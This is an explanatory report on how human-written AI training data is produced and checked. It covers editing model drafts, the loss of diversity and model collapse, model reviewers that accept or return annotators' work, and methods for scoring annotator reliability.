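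NVIDIA excluded from editing the responses that most critics had called "perfectly helpful", which it believed no one could meaningfully improve, and those they had called "not helpful", which would have needed a complete rewrite. Editing works best between these extremes, when a draft has the right structure and a few faults that the annotator can find. Writing from scratch is better when most of the draft must be replaced or when checking it takes longer than answering the question, as it seems to have done for many of Meta's pictures.

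A simple calculation shows how editing can make good drafts worse. Let p be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, r the share of those that the editor repairs, and d the share of sound drafts that the editor damages. Then:

error rate after editing = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d

Suppose an editor repairs 60% of faulty drafts (the repair rate, r) and damages 5% of sound ones (the damage rate, d). If 20% of the drafts are faulty, editing reduces the error rate to 12%, but if only 5% are faulty, editing raises it to 6.75%. Editing reduces the error rate only when the share of faulty drafts is greater than d / (r + d), which is 7.7% in this example. As models improve, fewer drafts are faulty and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so r falls and the threshold rises.

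These rates are invented, and the best direct evidence is more favorable to human editors. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models an earlier answer and let them keep or change it. The tasks were guessing a reviewer's movie rating from the review, answering multiple-choice math questions, and reasoning about the order of events. Non-experts did at least as much good as harm in nearly every combination of task and source of the earlier answer. This held even for movie ratings, where models' first answers were closer to the truth than people's. People changed answers less often than models did, and more of their changes were improvements.

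But most of those answers were a single number or letter, and the main experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025. Someone revising a long answer from a current model has many more chances to introduce a mistake. Translation editors changed even finished human translations when they believed the texts were drafts.

Specific criticism may help an editor leave the good parts of a draft alone. NVIDIA trained one editing model with feedback and another without it, then had both revise a strong model's answers. On Arena Hard, the unedited answers scored 85.0, those edited without feedback 84.5, and those edited with feedback 86.4. This is only weak evidence, because the differences are within the margin of error, the model without feedback did better on easier prompts, and the editors were models rather than people.

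Another approach is to predict which drafts need editing. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes a prompt for having a language model estimate the probability that a human editor would change an answer. A vendor could skip editing the answers with a low probability, but it would then miss any errors in them that the model overlooked.

A vendor can adapt Meta's blind comparison to test whether its own editors improve the drafts. Reviewers would see a sample of drafts, each beside its edited version, in random order and without labels, and choose the better of each pair. This would also test the assumption behind the "edited > chosen" ranking.

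## Loss of diversity when people edit drafts instead of writing

Comparing drafts with their edited versions can show that each text improved, but not whether the texts became more alike. Suppose 100 annotators each write an email asking a landlord to return a deposit. Writing from scratch, some would open with the date they moved out, and others with the amount owed, a mention of the lease or a friendly greeting. If they instead edit drafts from one model that nearly always opens with a greeting, most will keep it because nothing is wrong with it. Every email may be good, but a model trained on them will learn to start such emails the same way almost every time.

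### What variety means and how to measure it

An email has little variety if it keeps repeating the same words, and a collection of them does if emails by different people resemble each other or express the opinions and habits of only some of the people who might have written them.

Variety within each text and variety across texts can change in opposite directions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied Indian and American writers who received suggestions from GPT-4o. With the suggestions, the Indian writers' essays had a more varied vocabulary but became more similar to each other and to the Americans' essays. Checking one essay at a time would have detected the more varied vocabulary but not the increased similarity.

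Three measures are common. One counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct n-grams = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Diversity can be measured as the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. When n = 1, this is the type-token ratio, which Toral used for edited translations. Counting longer runs across a whole collection can show stock phrases that recur from text to text.

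Average pairwise similarity is the average similarity between each text and every other text written for the same prompt. Researchers often compute it from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Typical values differ greatly between embedding models, so differences are informative mainly within one study.

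Entropy suits choices that can be sorted into categories, such as the opening of an email:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in category i. Five equally common openings have an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Suppose every draft uses the same opening, 60% of writers keep it, and the rest choose evenly among all five. The draft's opening then appears in 68% of emails (60% plus a fifth of 40%) and each of the others in 8%. Entropy falls to about 1.54 bits, equivalent to 2.9 equally common openings. The chance that two random emails open the same way rises from 20% to 49%.

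### Essays written with two kinds of model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience. In each session, a participant wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Pressing a key brought up five continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text.

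The researchers collected 100 essays of each type, on the same ten topics, and had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points:

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

(The values in the last row depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but their order was the same at every cutoff tested.) The loss of diversity was statistically significant with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3, although writers used both models equally. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled each other more than GPT-3's did, which probably explains the difference. The words people typed themselves were as varied as those in unassisted essays, so the loss came from the model text they kept.

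This matters for annotation because the models that draft responses have usually had similar training on human preferences. An annotator also starts with a complete draft and may keep far more than a third of it.

### Better stories that resemble each other

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) compared eight-sentence stories by 293 people, who were randomly assigned to write alone, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) than those by people who wrote alone. The least creative writers gained the most.

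The assisted stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five. These increases equal 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range among unassisted stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits while the collection gets narrower. A vendor that pays for the quality of each response has the same problem.

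Seeing a model's ideas doesn't always reduce diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people with high exposure to AI ideas produced a more diverse pool of ideas than people who saw none. The effect presumably depends on whether the model's ideas differ from each other and from what people would have thought of on their own.

Newer models still narrow the range of ideas in people's writing. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analyzed essays by 247 people, some of whom received short comments from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 as they wrote. Comments from one assistant raised the average similarity of ideas from 0.735 to 0.748. The change is small, but these writers saw at most 50 words of advice at a time and no draft.

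### Ideas and wording

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) separated the effect of model suggestions on ideas from their effect on wording. In the study, 644 people invented metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class and briefly explained each one. One group worked alone, a second could use metaphors and explanations suggested by GPT-4o, and a third invented the metaphor first and then saw suggested explanations.

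Metaphors became more alike in the second group but did not change significantly in the third. When the researchers measured each metaphor together with its explanation, they found that responses had become more alike in both assisted groups, and at least as much in the third as in the second. Help with wording left people's ideas varied but made their explanations more uniform. A full draft supplies both ideas and wording, so an edited response can lose variety in both.

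The closest test of editing itself comes from Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* Each short story passed through a plan, a first version, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains people did everything, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did. In the rest, people took one role and the model did the remaining work. The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between final stories:

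| What people did | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Revised the model's stories | 0.40 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first version from the model's plan | 0.28 |
| Reviewed the model's stories | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

Human revision closed about 60% of the gap in diversity between all-model and all-human stories. Comments from human reviewers closed hardly any of it, because the model's revisions mostly didn't incorporate them. The human revisers were asked for the most creative story possible, so they removed or transformed parts of the plot. Annotators correcting a draft would probably restore less variety, since someone who has to fix errors and leave the rest alone has no reason to make such changes.

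Some convergence also happens without a model. In the all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the first version and the second revision. To measure how much diversity model drafts remove, a vendor should therefore compare edited drafts with unassisted answers that have gone through the same review.

### Whose style and opinions survive

Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people, about half Indian and half American, write about a favorite food, public figure and holiday, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some saw short completions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without the completions and 0.54 with them.

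The researchers compared each country's assisted essays with the other country's unassisted ones and found that Indian essays had moved further toward the American style than American essays had toward the Indian style. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first holiday was always Christmas. Three Indian participants who received suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, but none of those without suggestions did. Descriptions of Diwali lost details such as the worship of the goddess Lakshmi and gained phrases like "joyous celebrations".

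The email task is the closest to ordinary annotation work because it has little obviously cultural content. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% when they had suggestions. Guessing the larger group every time would have scored about 55%. The samples are small, but if a developer hires annotators in many countries to get a range of styles, a shared drafting model could remove much of that range, and counting annotators by country would not reveal the loss.

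Opinions can also narrow, as when crowd workers' category labels moved toward GPT-4's. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had a model write much of the text took a neutral position 69% more often than people without access to one. These heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. People who used the model lightly, or refused to have it write for them, produced essays much like the unassisted ones. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

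The same researchers gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only grammar. One such correction reversed an essay's conclusion that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Annotators who tell a model what is wrong and let it make the revision, as Meta allowed for Llama 3, may likewise get changes they did not ask for.

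### What happens in training

The loss of diversity could grow if a model trained on less varied text writes the next set of drafts. The extreme case is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the one before.

Rare forms disappear first. Suppose a model uses a particular opening in one of every 20,000 emails it writes, and the next model learns from a random sample of 20,000 of those emails. The chance that the opening never appears in the sample is (1 − 1/20,000)^20,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the new model has no other source for it, later generations are unlikely to recover it.

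*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes a mathematical version of the same process. Fit a normal distribution to some data, draw a sample from it, fit a new distribution to the sample, and repeat. The variance eventually shrinks to zero. With n samples per round and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance after t rounds is:

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

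With 100 samples per round, half of the diversity is lost after 69 rounds. This assumes that training in each round uses only the previous round's output, with no new human data.

In the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models collapsed when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when it was added to the real data. How much protection keeping the real data gives is disputed. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites later work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. If every round adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, real data makes up a tenth of the total after nine rounds.

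Adding fresh human data each round keeps that share from shrinking. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which this prevented collapse. A simple model shows why. Treat variety as variance, set the variance of human text at 1, and assume that human and model text have the same average. If each model loses a share c of the variance in its training data, and a share h of every training set is fresh human text, variance settles at:

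h / (1 − (1 − h)(1 − c))

With c = 10%, variance falls to zero if no fresh human text is added. It settles at 34% of the human level when 5% of the text is fresh human text, at 71% when the share is 20%, and at 91% when it is 50%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a modest, steady supply of human text can limit a loss that would otherwise continue.

Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports both that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that a sufficiently high ratio of real data keeps models stable. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "collapse" means, since researchers have used the word for errors that grow without limit, output that concentrates on a few forms, and the buildup of a model's quirks.

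These studies of model collapse divide text into human-written and model-generated, and edited drafts fit neither category. An annotator who rewrites a paragraph adds new human text, while one who approves the draft unchanged only selects model text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves human filtering of generated data to future work.

In the example with five email openings, 68% of emails use the draft's opening after one round. Suppose the next model uses that opening in every draft, and again 60% of annotators keep it while the rest choose evenly among the five. The share stays at 68% and entropy at 1.54 bits, however many rounds follow. If the next model instead used each opening as often as it appeared in the training data, some of the lost variety would return. Editing can therefore cause a lasting loss of variety without collapse, as long as enough people keep making their own choices.

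Diversity would fall further if annotators changed less as drafts improved, or if their own choices began to follow the model's. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen strategies from a model kept producing more similar ideas after the help ended. Padmakumar and He found no such increase in similarity in the text people typed themselves, but they studied single essays rather than months of work with the same model.

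Developers train a model on an enormous amount of other text before fine-tuning it. The more realistic risk from edited drafts is therefore a model that can answer in many ways but nearly always uses one. That may be harmless or even desirable for a factual question with one good answer, but it matters more for advice, fiction and questions on which people disagree.

### Ways to keep variety

If the drafts themselves used the five openings equally often, entropy would stay at 2.32 bits even if 60% of annotators kept what they were given. Getting such drafts takes more than asking one model several times. When Wan and Kalman (2025) ran the same story prompt 30 times for *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. That similarity may be why five ideas helped so little in Doshi and Hauser's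 experiment.

Wan and Kalman then had a model write plots as ten invented characters with different backgrounds and tastes. Plots from different characters had an average similarity of 83. People who wrote stories with access to these plots produced a collection at least as varied as that of people working alone. But there were only 97 stories, and the researchers estimated a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Using varied characters is promising, but the experiment doesn't show that it eliminates the loss of diversity.

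Models imitating different people can't replace human writers as a source of variety. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate each of their participants, using details such as age, education and native language. Every set of metaphors the models wrote this way was less varied than every human set, including the one by people who had taken ideas from GPT-4o. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest setting went beyond that point, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

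There is little evidence that using drafts from different companies' models preserves diversity. When Kumar and colleagues gave writers both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the average similarity of the writers' ideas was 0.737, almost the same as without assistance. But the two models were also assigned different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence, which may have mattered more than the choice of models. The difference from a single assistant was not quite statistically significant, and more writers felt overwhelmed or confused. The three models that revised essays also changed them in a common direction, which is another reason not to expect much from changing suppliers alone.

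A model could also supply an outline for the annotator to write from, which should keep the wording varied but still narrows the content. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, stories that people wrote from the model's plans had a diversity of about 0.35 even before the model revised them, well below the all-human level. Reversing the roles works better for ideas. When people wrote the plan and the model did everything else, final diversity was 0.36, and raters found the stories about as creative as the all-model ones. Because the model writes the prose, this arrangement is better suited to data meant to teach content than to data meant to teach style.

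The most dependable remedy is to have people write some of the responses without a draft. If unassisted writers wrote 20% of the landlord emails, the draft's opening would appear in 58% of all the emails instead of 68%, and entropy would rise from 1.54 to 1.81 bits. That fifth of the emails would recover about a third of the lost entropy, because unassisted writers mostly use openings that have become rare. The vendor could also compare their emails with the edited ones to measure how much variety the drafts had removed.

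The vendor should assign the prompts at random, since a reserve of only easy questions would not represent the rest. Choosing annotators who don't spend the rest of the week editing that model's drafts may also help, in case its patterns carry over into their own writing. Dong and Yakura's results suggest recruiting people with different native languages. Without AI, their metaphors were more varied than those of native English speakers and received similar ratings. Among people using AI, those who worked in their own language and had the results translated into English produced the most varied metaphors. That comparison was exploratory, but a vendor with an international workforce could test it cheaply.

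## Model reviewers that accept or return submitted work

Even annotators who write without starting from a draft usually need a reviewer to accept their work, and at several vendors the first reviewer is now a model. Researchers call this model an LLM judge, while vendors call it an autorater or a QC agent.

### From submission to verdict

When an annotator submits the email asking the landlord for the deposit, the review might go like this:

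1. Ordinary code checks anything it can count, such as empty fields or an email over 150 words.
2. A model receives the guidelines, the prompt and the email, and grades each criterion, such as whether the email cites an invented law.
3. Software combines the grades into a score and compares it with a pass mark.
4. An email that passes joins the training set or goes to a person for a final look. One that fails goes back to the annotator with comments.

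*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber's data-labeling business that runs these checks while people are still writing. A language model splits the client's instructions into single rules, and each rule goes to the simplest check that can handle it. Code counts words, a small Gemini model detects problems such as a missing greeting, and a larger one evaluates qualities such as tone. The median wait is 2.3 seconds.

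The researchers tested the system on synthetic conversations, each with one planted violation of a 20-rule guideline. Code found every formatting error and raised no false alarms. On subjective rules, the larger model found 88% of the violations, but only 40% of its flags were correct. A model also supplied the reference answers for these rules, so some of the flags counted as false may have been reasonable. The larger model did somewhat better on subjective rules when it was given all 20 rules at once, probably because tone depends on the whole conversation, but that took 37 seconds. Uber therefore shows flags as suggestions that annotators can dismiss, and the researchers advise against rejecting work automatically on subjective grounds.

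The reviewer described in Toloka's *LLM QA* runs separately for each criterion and can open web pages or run code to check a claim. Besides "pass" and "fail", it can return "unable to verify" when a link is broken or the guidelines are ambiguous.

### Two ways to calculate the score

Wang and colleagues at Meta describe two scoring rules. The first starts from a maximum score and subtracts a penalty for each error:

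score = M − (e₁m₁ + e₂m₂ + … + eₙmₙ)

M is the maximum score, each e is the penalty for one type of error, and each m is the number of times that error occurs. For example, if M is 100 and the penalties are 40 points for an invented fact and 5 for a typo, an email with one invented fact and two typos scores 50.

The second rule is a weighted sum, like the rubric rewards used in training, but it divides each grade g by the highest possible grade G:

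score = w₁(g₁/G₁) + w₂(g₂/G₂) + … + wₙ(gₙ/Gₙ)

In Meta's example, a response gets 3 out of 5 for helpfulness (weight 30%), 2 out of 5 for truthfulness (30%) and 5 out of 5 for harmlessness (40%). Its score is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.40, or 70%.

With a pass mark of 70%, that response would enter the training data because its perfect grade for harmlessness offsets its poor grade for truthfulness. A developer that wants to keep out invented facts needs to set a minimum grade for truthfulness or deduct heavily for each one.

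### Meta's test of a model reviewer

Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade annotators' answers to questions about pictures as "good", "minimum" or "insufficient" on four criteria: comprehensiveness, grammar and presentation, following instructions, and tone. Seventeen researchers then reviewed the grades. In a sample of 397 answers, the model and the researchers gave the same grades on all four criteria 79.55% of the time.

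That figure flatters the model, because both sides graded most answers "good". Comprehensiveness, which had the lowest agreement at 83.08%, shows the problem:

| | Good | Minimum | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 89.82% | 8.82% | 1.36% |
| Researchers | 81.22% | 14.82% | 3.95% |

A program that graded every answer "good" would have matched the researchers about 81% of the time. Chance agreement is (0.8982 × 0.8122) + (0.0882 × 0.1482) + (0.0136 × 0.0395), or about 74%, so kappa is only about 0.34. (This is approximate, since the percentages in the table seem to come from more reviews than the agreement rate does.)

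The model marked down about 10% of answers for comprehensiveness, while the researchers marked down 19%. It therefore caught at most 54% of the answers that the researchers marked down. Many of the researchers still complained that it was too harsh, perhaps because its unfair criticisms were easier to notice than the faults it missed.

The design also favored agreement, because the researchers saw the model's grades first and had to enter their own only if they disagreed. This made anchoring likely, and agreeing saved work. The four criteria left out factual accuracy, which had suffered most on some types of question when Meta's annotators worked from model drafts. Llama 3 70B is obsolete, but a test of any current model with this design would have the same problems.

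### What each kind of mistake costs

Precision (the share of rejections that were justified) and recall (the share of faulty submissions that the reviewer rejected) are more informative than overall agreement.

Low precision means annotators redo good work, possibly without pay, and some will change a correct answer to a wrong one. The developer waits longer and may lose good but unusual answers. With low recall, bad examples enter the training set, where probably nobody will look at them again.

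Toloka tested its reviewer on more than 300 real submissions, deliberately weighted toward hard cases, and compared its verdicts with those of senior human reviewers. Rejections had a precision of 75.6% and a recall of 79.5%, and the reviewer passed 89.9% of the sound submissions.

These rates imply that roughly 28% of the submissions were faulty. Precision would be much lower in a project with fewer faults. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were faulty and the reviewer kept the same error rates, it would return about 40 of them along with 96 sound ones, so 71% of its rejections would be wrong. Ordinary work has fewer borderline cases, which should reduce false rejections, but a vendor can't assume that benchmark precision will carry over to its projects.

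Toloka accepts the lower precision because it considers passing bad work worse than sending good work to a human reviewer. That is reasonable if a person checks the rejected work before it goes back to the annotator. Otherwise, the annotator has to deal with any mistaken rejections.

Scale AI made a similar trade-off in checking answers to PhD-level problems. Two models solve each problem separately and debate if they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, and a third gives the verdict. On Scale's own dataset, this method caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. Across its tests, the share of correct answers flagged as wrong also rose, by an average of 29 percentage points.

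Half of the test answers were wrong, while the final human reviewers in Scale's production work had been flagging about 9%. At that rate, for every 100 answers, the debate would catch about 5 more errors and raise 26 more false alarms. Scale ran these tests with 2025 models, so current ones may catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

### How well models grade expert work

Recent models can match experts when judging one criterion at a time. *PRBench* (2025) had models and pairs of experts decide whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion in a rubric. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535.

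Models and people agree more often when grades are coarser. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), models' grades matched people's with an average F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no criteria, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when a third grade allowed partial credit. Part of that drop is expected with three options instead of two. Meta's reviewer also had three options.

Accepting or returning a whole submission also requires a pass mark, and models are much less reliable at applying one. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared ratings from 33 combinations of model and prompt with ratings by people who had worked in the relevant occupation. The workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. They rated 61.1% of responses acceptable, while the share rated acceptable by the models ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, depending on the model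 and prompt.

All 33 models ranked the responses better than chance, but a model can rank work well and still accept or reject the wrong submissions if its scores run too high or too low. If a paralegal rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a model rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their rankings are identical. With a pass mark of 7, the paralegal accepts three and the model accepts none. The scores Claude Opus 4.7 gave were on average 3.2 points lower than the workers' scores.

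Lyu and Thompson could remove most of this bias by adjusting the models' scores to fit human ratings. Even then, the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Each response had only one rating, so some of that variation is disagreement among the workers. Still, a vendor could adjust its model reviewer to accept the right number of submissions and find that many of those accepted should have been returned.

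Most of these tests used answers written by models, and results may differ for answers written by people. *BenGER* (2026) studied German legal reasoning, using one expert's grades as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini was good enough to replace a human grader on human-written solutions but not on model-written ones. A vendor whose annotators edit model drafts should therefore test its model reviewer on edited drafts.

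When a model reviewer performs badly, vendors often rewrite its criteria. Wang and colleagues report that better definitions raised precision by 11% and recall by 6%. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made models agree more with each other but no more with people. Clearer criteria can therefore make verdicts more consistent without bringing them closer to human judgment, so a vendor needs fresh human grades to check whether the reviewer has improved.

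### Preferences for length and familiar text

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes several known biases in LLM judges. When comparing two responses, models can be influenced by which comes first. They also favor text they generated themselves, and later research linked this preference to the text's familiarity to the model, regardless of who wrote it. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) lists a preference for longer outputs and a tendency to grade generously. In that study, a model gave every system's lesson activities nearly top marks on several criteria and distinguished between them less well than expert teachers did.

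Model reviewers' preference for model-written text can contradict human judgment. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined 15 pairs of research papers, each pairing one by a person with one by a model, where model reviewers had scored the model's paper much higher. People judged the human paper better in 56.7% of cases and the model's better in 33.3%. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the pairs with the largest score gaps, but the model reviewers' preference appeared with several reviewing models.

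An annotator who keeps a draft's phrasing may therefore be more likely to pass than one who rewrites it in their own words. Length bias also favors work based on drafts, since Meta's annotators wrote longer answers when they had drafts. Confident wording may help too, because a reviewer that can't check a claim has little else to judge it by.

Shuffling the order of two responses deals with position bias. To reduce other biases, TELUS Digital has several different models vote. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did. But voting can't remove a preference that all the models share.

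### Checks that run while people write

Labelbox's *New AI-powered code and grammar critic improve quality and efficiency* (2024) announced a grammar and code checker that let annotators apply a model's rewording with one click. Newer tools comment on the substance of the work. TELUS Digital's annotators can press "Get Live Feedback" before they submit. Customers can choose review by people, by models or by both, so a dataset can reach a developer without a human reviewer checking it.

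Toloka's *Quality human data, engineered for scale* describes a tool that checks experts' work against the guidelines as they write. Customers can adjust how much it helps. Toloka describes all the output as human-generated, though answers that experts change in response to the tool are model-assisted. Toloka's reviewer uses questions to help annotators find an error themselves, and Scale's reviewer never tells them the correct answer. Both designs leave more of the reasoning to the annotator, who still learns that the model has flagged a possible problem.

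Vendors usually judge these tools by how often people act on the feedback. At Uber, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the problems flagged over a month, and the researchers counted the other 18% as false alarms. In the synthetic test, only 62% to 67% of flags were correct. Real work may have contained more errors, but some annotators may also have accepted false alarms because that was easier than deciding whether the tool was wrong.

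Scale reports that 15% of experts engaged with its live feedback and that 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the correct one. It gives no figure for experts who changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which a vendor would need to judge the net effect.

### Writing to please the reviewer

Annotators who get a verdict within seconds can learn what the model reviewer accepts. If it keeps returning short emails to a landlord as incomplete, annotators will start adding a deadline, a legal reference and a summary of the lease, whether or not the tenant needs them. Because everyone gets the same feedback, responses can become more alike even when nobody sees a model's draft.

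Repeated attempts also let more faulty work through. With Toloka's recall of 79.5%, a faulty submission has a 20.5% chance of passing. If each reworded version had the same independent chance, the probability of passing within three attempts would be 1 − 0.795³, or about 50%. The real figure is probably lower because verdicts on similar texts are not independent, but an annotator who reads the comments can do better than reword at random.

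None of these vendors has published a measurement of how much annotators adapt in this way. *LLM-REVal* offers indirect evidence from research papers that a model reviewer scored higher after revision. People found improvements in 81 of the 174 issues that editing could have fixed. The paper presents this as support for the higher scores, but more than half of these issues had not improved.

Human audits can catch faults the model reviewer misses if they include accepted work. In the earlier example with 1,000 submissions, the reviewer passes 864, of which 10 are faulty. Auditors who look only at rejections will find the 96 false alarms but none of the 10 faulty submissions that passed. A random sample of 200 accepted submissions would contain only two or three faulty ones, so the audit has to be fairly large or run continuously.

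Auditors should also grade the work before they see the model's verdict. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) uses a weaker safeguard, in which people see the model's suggested label but must select one themselves instead of clicking "approve". Another option is to grade a sample on criteria that the automated feedback never mentions. If scores rise on the criteria the feedback covers and stay flat on the rest, annotators are probably writing to satisfy the model reviewer.

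Counting appeals is a poor substitute for auditing a model reviewer's decisions. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), where a model checked crowd workers' written explanations, cites an appeal rate under 10% as a sign that its quality control worked. But workers who can satisfy the reviewer with a quick change have little reason to appeal, even if their original explanation was right.

At Scale, a model also checks the human auditors. In *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, an operations lead told Asplund that Claude is given the submissions, the auditors' feedback and the project's rules, and flags feedback that seems to break the rules. Its accuracy rose from about 40% to 85% after the team clarified the rules and split each judgment into 25 to 30 criteria. Specialists make the final decision and reject one or two flags in ten, but they see the model's summary of the problem first.

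According to Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), the company deploys model reviewers only once they match expert human reviewers, and AI labs accept 97% of its data on the first pass. Scale gives no error rates for the model reviewers. The acceptance rate depends on how closely the labs check the data, and a lab that checks it with a similar model could miss the same faults as Scale's reviewers.

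## Scoring annotators by agreement with a model

Vendors accept or return individual submissions, but they also need to know which annotators are reliable over hundreds of submissions. They can use annotators' reliability scores to decide who gets more work and whose label counts when people disagree. Most items have no known correct answer, so vendors infer reliability from an annotator's agreement with trusted answers, other annotators or a model.

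### Gold items and majority votes

The simplest score is the share of gold items an annotator gets right, but it is imprecise. An annotator who gets 45 of 50 right scores 90% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so their true accuracy could easily be 85%.

Gold items are hard to find for preference data because many pairs of responses have no clear winner. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold item should have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work. They use a reward model to pick the pairs where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and suggest that experts check them. On the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most confident, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried.

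They also ran a test with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Some got these gold items, while others got obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every gold item right were more accurate on the ordinary work than those who missed one, and this gap was larger than for the obvious checks.

Majority voting can score annotators without trusted answers. The vendor counts how often an annotator matches the majority of the other people who labeled the same items, leaving out the annotator's own vote because it would help decide the majority. But a plain majority gives careless and careful votes equal weight.

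### Estimating the annotators and the answers together

Dawid and Skene published the standard solution in 1979. Their method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each true label. For example, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) uses data from 18 people who judged whether chemical compounds were appropriate to synthesize. It gives their typical accuracy as 90.5% for one true label and 71.7% for the other, a difference that a single score would hide.

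The true labels are unknown, so the method treats them as hidden variables. Let T_i(k) be the current probability that item i's true label is k. At the start, this is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. The calculation then alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate the annotators.** The probability that annotator j gives label l when the true label is k is

   π_j(k, l) = (sum of T_i(k) over items that j labeled l) / (sum of T_i(k) over all items that j labeled)

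   The overall share of items with true label k, written p(k), is the average of T_i(k).

2. **Estimate the answers.** For each item, multiply p(k) by π_j(k, l) for every annotator j who labeled it, where l is the label that j gave. Do this for each possible k, then scale the results to add up to 1. These are the new values of T_i(k).

The steps repeat until the numbers barely change. Suppose annotators A, B and C each label the same 20 responses as harmful or safe:

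| Who said "harmful" | Responses | Majority label | Probability of harmful after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 | Harmful | 99.8% |
| A and B | 3 | Harmful | 96% |
| C and one other | 2 | Harmful | 88% |
| Only A or only B | 2 | Safe | 25% |
| Only C | 1 | Safe | 8% |
| Nobody | 7 | Safe | 0.4% |

The majority labels ten responses harmful and ten safe. Measured against those labels, A and B each caught 9 of the 10 harmful responses and C caught 7. Each of them also called one safe response harmful. For a response that only A called harmful, the second step compares these products:

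harmful: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0135

safe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405

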